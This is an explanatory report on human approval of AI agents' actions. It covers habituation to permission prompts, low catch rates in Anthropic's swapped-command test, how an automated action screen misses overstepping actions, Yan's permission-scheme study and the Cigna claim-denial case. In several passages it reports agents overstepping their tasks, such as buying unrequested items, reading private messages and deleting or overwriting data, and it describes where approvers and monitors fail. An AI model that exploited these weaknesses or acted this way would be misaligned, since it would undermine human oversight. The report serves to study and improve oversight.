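The review exposed the problem in all five tasks, but the researchers had chosen tasks with known problems and ran each version only once. The review also included instructions on what the agent should look for, so some of the benefit may have come from these rather than from the organised evidence. No one tested whether users made better decisions with the monitors' findings.

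The experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides more direct evidence about people. Participants approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt included the exact action, the user's restriction and the history. Those details were accurate, whereas the summaries in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies included any false claims from the agent's record. This may be why extra information helped in Hossain's experiment but didn't change the share of errors people caught in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies. But the tasks and displays also differed, so a proper test would give people the same kind of summary, with one version based on the agent's account and the other on an independent record.

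### Whether better explanations would solve the problem

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues relate their work to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. For example, if software is right 90% of the time, a person 70% and the two together 85%, the combination is more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the software alone.

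That finding is a reason not to assume that adding a person always improves accuracy. But it is an average across many tasks, and an approver's main job is often to prevent rare, serious mistakes, which can be worthwhile even if average accuracy falls. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite several later studies in which people working with an agent did better than the agent alone. In the 2026 experiments, a person's contribution could be lost even after they found an error. Participants who noticed the estimated youth price, for instance, still couldn't produce the right answer.

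Better explanations might have helped people find more errors. Participants had less than an hour to learn an unfamiliar display, and the third study was too small to rule out a substantial gain in accuracy. Many participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. Putting "youth price estimated, not found" at the top of the aquarium answer would probably have alerted more than half of the people affected.

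Explanations and activity records help people find errors when the agent's record contains the relevant fact. The record of the pizza order gave the wrong number of items, so a clearer version would still have been wrong, and the user could find the error only by looking in the cart. A better explanation of the tuna search could not have listed recipes that the agent never found. To find them, software would have had to compare the list with the website, or the user would have had to search the website independently. If the agent's record is wrong or incomplete, making it easier to read may make the user more confident without making the answer more reliable.

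Some disagreements are about what the user wants rather than about facts. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. An explanation can show which calculation the agent used, but the user still has to decide which one they want. Participants liked it when the agent asked about such choices, especially if it grouped the questions, but being asked about every small choice would soon become a burden.

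Checking also takes time. Participants in the third study spent nearly four minutes on each answer even with the new display, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Participants could use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Repeating the task is a reliable check if the person does it carefully, but it takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

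Tests of a new explanation should therefore include wrong answers and measure how many of them people catch. Users' speed and confidence are easier to measure, but a company that relied on them would have chosen the new display in the third study, even though people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

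## What repeated approval does to attention

In Grunde-McLaughlin's studies, people spent several minutes checking each of the web-browsing agent's answers, and about half of the answers were wrong. A developer who uses a coding agent may answer dozens of permission prompts a day, each within seconds, and nearly all of them are for harmless commands. The repetition and the rarity of harmful requests could both make the developer more likely to miss one.

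### Habituation

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times without consequence. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it over three weeks. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three of its apps every weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting photos or recording through the microphone at any time, and had tested them on those four.

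The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day. Just over a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% at the end. The store kept changing the warning's appearance for the other students, sometimes with an animation, and their refusal rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

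Changing the warning's appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline, which suggests that much of it came from students no longer noticing what the warning said. Students may also have had other reasons to stop obeying. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden one, and some may have decided that the warnings didn't matter. Refusing an app also meant having to find another. But both groups had these reasons, so they don't explain why the decline was smaller when the appearance changed. In a separate experiment, Vance and colleagues tracked eye movements and brain activity and found that attention to warnings fell over a five-day week and partly recovered between days.

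An approver may be inattentive even at an agent's first prompt. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced this carryover. A developer who has spent the morning closing update reminders may therefore pay less attention to a permission prompt that looks like one.

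### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that made the effect widely known, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards were rare.

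In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why this happens. Rarity had no consistent effect on how well people could tell a target from something else, but it made them much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. This may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

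Some reluctance is reasonable. Suppose an unfamiliar name in a command is ten times as common in harmful requests as in good ones. If half of all requests are harmful, a request with such a name has about a 91% chance of being harmful. If 1% are harmful, the chance is about 9%, and someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should approve. But in the earlier calculation, where the harm was 200 times the benefit, the highest acceptable risk was about 0.5%, so an approver should still stop and check. People go wrong when they adjust to how rare harm is without considering how bad it would be.

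Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An approver gets similar feedback when one command after another runs without trouble.

Another explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which the target appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The remedy may depend on which explanation is right. Someone who sees the warning sign but doesn't act on it may need a reminder of the stakes, but someone whose mind is wandering will miss the reminder too.

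### Approval rate and catch rate

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the high rate suggests that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because if 97% of requests are safe, someone who judged every request perfectly would also approve 97% of them.

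The table shows three imaginary approvers who each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful.

| Approver | Good requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 0 | 30 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses whatever looks unfamiliar | 20 | 10 | 97% | 33% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 29 | 1 | 97% | 3% |

The approval rate is even less informative when harm is rarer. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an approver who goes from catching every harmful request to catching none raises their approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

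Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its commands. This difference doesn't show that people are careless about commands, because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. These users chose not to be asked, but their settings don't show how many dangerous commands they would have caught.

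### The swapped-command test

To measure a catch rate, a researcher has to know which requests are harmful, so Anthropic included a known harmful request in each session of a study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text was different.

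Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, an automated check that can replace most permission prompts, and it blocked 937 (89%). Testers approved 800 of the commands that the check blocked and refused 6 of those it allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
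| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If people's mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They refused 6, so they were less likely than usual to stop a command that the check had missed. These commands may simply have looked less dangerous to people too.

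Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random.

Repetition within the session also explains only a small part of the result. If testers had kept refusing 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. Most of them approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

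This was a company's test of its own product, published when it announced that the product would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no data to lose, so developers working on their own company's systems might look more closely. In its account of the study, Anthropic also does not report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands. Without that rate, the 89% is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

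The 13.6% is therefore not a general catch rate for human approvers. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% to 76% of harmful requests, depending on the prompt, but half the requests they saw were harmful. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to everyday work with an agent. But that command was clearly dangerous, while the deletion in the database example looks routine and would be harder to catch.

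### Careful developers

Most of the careful code reviewers surveyed by Wu and colleagues still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Across all respondents, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secret or sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so developers look harder at some requests than at others.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also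 reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, less often approved destructive commands and three other types of sensitive action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

The survey answers describe habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without a close look may be sensible, so the answers do not show how often people catch problems. Wu and colleagues leave to future research whether people review less closely as requests accumulate in a session. Anthropic's test is early evidence that they do.

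### Three approval schemes compared

If too many prompts make people pay less attention, asking less often should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared two ways of asking less often with asking about everything. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

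One group had to approve or refuse every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight go ahead and referring the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped the task. The third group began by setting rules for whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

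| Scheme | Average prompts per person | Average time spent, including setting rules | Overstepping actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Let a model screen the actions | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Follow the user's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

With screening, seven of the ten prompts were for overstepping actions, compared with seven of 18 when the assistant asked about everything. Given the low-prevalence effect, this higher share should have led people to refuse more of those actions, but participants approved 46% of them with screening and 40% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement. The prompts described each action neutrally and didn't recommend an answer, so participants may not have realised that being asked was itself a reason for suspicion.

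The rules blocked least, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". As a result, 199 of the 245 overstepping actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those prompts (67%).

This approval rate leaves out people who had already forbidden a category, and they would probably have refused more often. But that can't explain the whole difference. For example, 31 of the 35 people in this group chose to decide about spending case by case, and 19 of them approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four are counted as refusals, 54% of the group approved, compared with 32% of those who had to decide about every action. Yan's data don't show why this group approved more often. Perhaps people who have just set rules feel they have already dealt with the risk.

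Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Of the 56 prompts Yan could match to such an answer, participants approved 24. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three schemes, so their sense of control did not indicate how much each scheme blocked.

People sometimes welcome an action that oversteps the task. When asked about every action, 88% of participants let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would be glad of. No real money or messages were at stake either. The blocking rates therefore show how far people let an assistant exceed its task, which is not quite how often they made a mistake. A day of 18 actions, which took about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, is also too short to show the effect of months of prompts.

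### Asking less often

A prompt about an action that can do no lasting harm wastes attention, so Yan's results don't mean that a system should ask about everything. Wu and colleagues suggest matching permissions to risk, so that low-risk actions go ahead without approval, risky ones need it, and a few are never allowed.

Anthropic's test suggests roughly how much removing harmless prompts could help. If doing so kept a person's catch rate at 17% instead of letting it fall to 5%, they would catch more than three times as many dangerous commands. They would still miss five out of six, so better prompts or another safeguard would also be needed.

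A system can also reduce approval requests by turning repeated approvals into permanent permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A developer who has clicked through fifty deletions without reading them hasn't shown that they want the next one. Yan suggests a safer version, in which the system proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after a user approves several messages to one colleague, the assistant might offer to stop asking about messages to that colleague but keep asking about new recipients.

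For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The action goes ahead unless the user cancels it (approval by exception), so the countdown suits only actions that an inattentive user could undo later.

Changing the appearance of prompts is easy and some evidence supports it, but students in the app-store experiment still accepted about a quarter of the forbidden apps after three weeks of warnings that varied in appearance. It may be better to reserve a distinctive design for the few prompts that matter, as long as the software can identify them.

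Designers could also plant fake dangerous requests to keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more detected cancers than having two people read each image. Occasional planted requests may be more useful for measuring how often approvers catch dangerous requests, which an organisation can't learn from its ordinary approval records.

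### Letting software screen requests

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, in which the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because the developer can review those changes later. A language model checks most other actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action.

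The check starts with a quick pass that leans towards blocking, then a slower pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overstepping actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Software therefore faces the same trade-off between the two errors as a person does. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, and these rates aren't comparable with the 89% from the August study, which used different commands.

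In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user would know what they meant, so they can still supply information that the software lacks.

Software also needs reliable information. In the database example, a check that read only the developer's messages and the agent's commands might be unable to distinguish the live database from the test copy. Anthropic has since given the check some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a destination for code is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

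Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using a language model to grade the harm. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

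### The hard cases that remain

Screening leaves the approver with fewer requests, a larger share of which are harmful, and both changes should make it easier to pay attention. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a check with the same error rates as Anthropic's earlier version refers every request it stops to an approver. It would stop about 8 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. The approver would then see about 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be harmful instead of one in 1,000.

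But the approver can also undo the check's work. If the blocks stood, they would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful requests. An approver who could overrule them and refused only 54% of the harmful requests, as Yan's participants did with overstepping actions after screening, would stop 4 or 5. An approver who refused only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, would stop 1 or 2. Auto mode avoids much of this by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to manual approval.

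The requests that an automated check passes on to a person are likely to be difficult. As Bainbridge warned about process operators, automating the easy part of the work leaves people with the hard part and less practice at it. A developer might see no requests for two hours and then have to judge a command after the check has blocked three actions in a row, without having seen the requests that led up to it or what the agent tried in between. Harmful actions that the check allows never reach the developer.

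A developer loses less context from screening if they wouldn't have read the earlier prompts anyway. Anthropic's testers rarely noticed a dangerous command after fifty prompts, so they probably hadn't learned much from those prompts. A developer who reads every request loses more, and Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier version of screening was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action by hand.

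A prompt could restore some of the missing context by showing why the check blocked the action and what the agent has tried since. If it showed that the check blocked the deletion because the plan named a different database, the developer would know where to look. If it showed only the command, a developer who believed the agent was using the test database might conclude that the check was too strict.

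## Time, competence and authority to refuse

A prompt that names the live database protects it only if the developer has time to read the prompt, knows enough to see what the name means, and has the authority to refuse. An approver can lack any of these even when every relevant fact is available.

### Denials signed in about a second

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, signed refusals to pay for care. Cigna had a list, called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it would accept for each diagnosis. A computer compared claims with the list and sent those that didn't match to company doctors, who refused them as not medically necessary. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

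The doctors were approving refusals to pay. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 of them. At the average of 1.2 seconds each, 50 would take a minute, which is still too short to read one patient's file. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records, so more time would have helped only if the doctors had used it to open the files.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid. This case doesn't show how many other refusals were wrong, and appeals wouldn't either, since Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

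Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) said it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, reviewed the claims after treatment, and refused less than 1% of its claims this way. It also said it automatically paid 94% of the claims subject to the review and that the technology only matched codes. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company said it sent mismatched claims to a physician, no more than 50 at a time, for individual review.

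The reply is relevant to how much harm the process could do, because a patient who has already had a test can lose money but not the test. However, the 94% covers claims that no doctor needed to see. The company and the former employees give conflicting accounts of what "individual review" involved, which is what matters for the refusals.

ProPublica's report also suggests why careful review was unattractive to Cigna. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Careful review of those claims would have cost more than it saved. Cigna could avoid that cost by continuing to pay every claim or by refusing claims without reading the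 files.

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023, and a congressional committee also wrote to the company about it, as ProPublica later reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the lawsuit continue. California law allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. He assumed the patients' allegations were true, as judges do at this stage, so the order does not establish what happened. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from these claims because Cigna had shown that PxDx was not used on their requests.

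In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an algorithm but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary. By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a joint filing, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Trial was set for 30 November 2027, and a second class action about PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

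### How many requests one person can review

An organisation can find out whether its approvers have enough time by multiplying the number of requests by the time a proper check takes. If one person receives 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, the reviews alone take ten hours. Someone who reviews for eight hours without a break gets through 160 and leaves 40. After five days the backlog is 200 requests.

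The time needed depends heavily on what a proper check involves. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 39 seconds to decide when they saw the full history. At that speed, 200 requests would take a little over two hours. People checking the web-browsing agent's answers needed nearly four minutes each, so 200 answers would take about thirteen hours. Cigna's 300,000 refusals took 100 hours in total, at 1.2 seconds each. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for the two months.

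Staffing for the average isn't enough, because requests arrive in clusters. In a standard model of queues, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average review time and u is the share of the working day that reviews take up. With three-minute reviews and an eight-hour day, 100 requests give u = 0.625 and an average wait of 5 minutes. With 150 requests, u is about 0.94 and the average wait is 45 minutes. Half as many requests again make the wait nine times as long, and from 160 requests a day the queue grows without limit. These are long-run averages, but they show why an approver with no spare time will feel pressure to hurry even if the daily total looks manageable.

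Adding agents can increase the number of actions to approve without increasing the number of approvers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists failures to expect when agents work together. One is that oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene.

An organisation in this position can hire more approvers, use automated screening to reduce the number of requests, or limit how many actions the agents may propose. It also has to decide what happens to requests nobody has reviewed. If they wait, the agents' work slows down. If they go ahead after an hour without a response, the organisation has replaced approval by consent with approval by exception.

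### Knowing enough and being free to refuse

Cigna's doctors had the medical training to judge the claims but, according to the former employees, didn't use it. The developer who released a feature in Go read every line but didn't know the language well enough to judge the code. An approver must at least be able to recognise what makes an action wrong. An employer could test this before giving someone the job by having them judge past requests whose outcomes are known.

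Authority depends partly on the controls on the screen. The approver needs to be able to refuse a request or hold it while they find out more, and to be sure that the agent will respect the answer. They also need to be able to refuse without being punished for it. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to read files would have looked slow, even if the rules allowed it. ProPublica didn't report whether anyone was punished for being slow.

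Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and separating the person who approves from anyone who benefits from approval. The second recommendation is hard to apply to a developer working alone, who wants the agent to finish and will have to wait if they refuse an action. A company could require such developers to get a colleague's approval for the few actions that could do lasting damage.

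### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build them in or specify them for the organisation using the system to put in place.

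The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The last column of the table shows how the list would apply to the database agent if the paragraph covered it, although the ability to delete a database would not by itself make a coding agent high-risk under the Act.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What this could give the developer |
|---|---|---|
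| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Knowledge that agents sometimes connect to the wrong database |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | A warning about automation bias |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | An understanding of what the delete command does |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to refuse the command, and perhaps to undo it |
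| (e) | Intervene, or stop it safely | A stop button |

A developer could have everything in the last column and still believe this command would change the test database. Clauses (a) and (b) mostly provide general knowledge, which Endsley distinguishes from awareness of a particular situation. Clause (c) concerns the system's output, which the developer read correctly. A regulator might interpret the duty to monitor in clause (a) as requiring the system to show which database it is using, but the text doesn't list the facts a person must see when deciding. It also sets no minimum time for a decision, and all five clauses apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

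Clause (b) relies on awareness of a bias to protect people from it, but training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial.

The fifth paragraph sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Two checks are less useful if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

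Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could include enough time, though the article doesn't specify this. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but including little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

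None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Whether oversight rules protect people

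Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement.

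Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask, because they follow bad advice and often override good advice. Yet he argues that the policies also make it easier to adopt flawed software, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. This gives the public a false sense of security and shifts blame for errors from those who chose the software to the official who used it.

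He doesn't conclude that software should decide alone. He would require an agency to show first that the software is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports whatever human oversight the agency proposes. The public would then review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

Defenders of oversight reply that people fail under particular conditions, which an organisation can change. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four requirements: the power to affect what the system does, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and intentions that fit the role. The position of an approver who has all four differs greatly from that of one who signs refusals in batches of 50. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to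 judge its actions while it runs.

The Cigna case gives some support to both sides. If the allegations are true, a rule requiring a doctor to decide allowed refusals made by a code-matching program to go out under doctors' signatures, much as Green would predict. But the same rule gave patients grounds to sue. According to Courthouse News, the judge also rejected the idea that a decision meets the terms of a patient's plan as long as a medical director "pushes the button".

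Much of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. The AI Act requires makers to design for effective oversight, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many bad outputs the overseers stop. Green's demand for evidence beforehand that oversight works seems right for decisions that can seriously harm people. One can accept it without believing that oversight always fails, but meeting it requires knowing which measures help.

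### Briefings and checkpoints

A briefing before a decision gives the approver the context they missed while the system was working. The process operators Bainbridge described came in early to get this context themselves. A briefing on an agent's work could be a thirty-second summary of the task, the changes so far and any departures from the plan, taken from system records rather than the agent's own account.

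Surgery offers some of the best evidence on briefings, although it concerns teams rather than people approving what software does. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist includes a pause before the first cut, when the team confirms the patient, the site and the operation and discusses likely problems. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals before and after the checklist was adopted and found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered 101 hospitals and found a smaller drop, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance.

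Neither study had a randomised control group, and the checklist contains more than a briefing. One possible reason for the weaker Canadian result is that some teams completed the form without having the conversation. A briefing for an approver could fail in the same way. A one-minute briefing for each of 200 requests would also add more than three hours to the day. Briefings therefore make most sense for a few consequential decisions.

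A checkpoint during the task lets the person correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. In the database example, the agent could have stopped when it first connected to the live database, long before it had anything to delete. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to doing so only at the end. This preference doesn't show whether people catch more errors that way.

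Whether checkpoints save time depends on how often agents make mistakes. Suppose a two-hour task contains one mistake, equally likely at any moment, and a reviewer always catches it at the next check. After the mistake, the agent does an average of an hour of useless work if the only check is at the end, but 15 minutes if there is a check every half hour. The three extra checks take nine minutes of the reviewer's time and save an average of 45 minutes of the agent's time when there is a mistake. If an agent's minute were worth as much as a person's, the extra checks would be worthwhile when more than one task in five contained a mistake. An agent's time is usually worth less, so the real threshold is higher. An action that nobody can undo needs a check before it happens, however rare mistakes are.

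### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An approver who reads the agent's recommendation first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view beforehand, which also leaves evidence of what they thought. In the database example, the prompt could ask which database the developer expects the command to change. The developer would answer "test", and software could compare this with the actual connection. Answering takes a few seconds, and the comparison exposes the false belief even if the developer is tired.

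Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested related designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

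This is direct evidence from a controlled experiment, but the task was low-stakes and much shorter than a working day. Making a full judgement in advance also takes a lot of time. If it added one minute to each three-minute review, 200 requests would take more than thirteen hours. It helps little when the approver knows nothing about the case until the agent explains it, and a guess made before that explanation could become an opinion they are reluctant to give up.

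### Rotation and manual work

Rotating approvers limits how long each one has to stay alert. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can stay vigilant for only about half an hour, and Vance and colleagues found that attention to warnings partly recovered between days. Both findings support rotation, but neither shows that it raises approvers' catch rate.

Each change of approver also loses context. If a newcomer needs 15 minutes to catch up, that takes a quarter of a one-hour shift but only about 6% of a four-hour one. Rotation therefore suits short requests that make sense on their own, such as insurance claims with the file attached. For a two-hour coding task, it may replace a tired approver with one who doesn't know what has happened, like the Air France captain when he returned to the cockpit.

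Keeping some work manual preserves the knowledge an approver needs to judge a proposal. The adaptive automation experiments found that a short manual period improved monitoring, but skills are kept or lost over a longer time. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument.

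For a developer, this suggests that typing commands by hand matters less than working out what a change will affect. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI assistance, but no trial has established how much practice a person who approves agents' actions would need. A developer who did one task in ten by hand would give up a tenth of the work the agent could have done, and would sometimes make mistakes that the agent wouldn't.

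### Planted test cases

An organisation can measure the catch rate in ordinary work by planting requests it knows to be harmful among the real ones. Anthropic's swapped-command test did this once per session.

Measuring a team's catch rate takes weeks. Suppose a team handles 200 requests a day and the organisation adds one planted case for every 100. After 25 working days, the team has seen 50 planted cases. If it stopped 40 of them, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. Even if it stopped all 50, the true rate could be as low as about 94%. Reviewing the planted cases takes two and a half hours, about 1% of the time spent on real requests.

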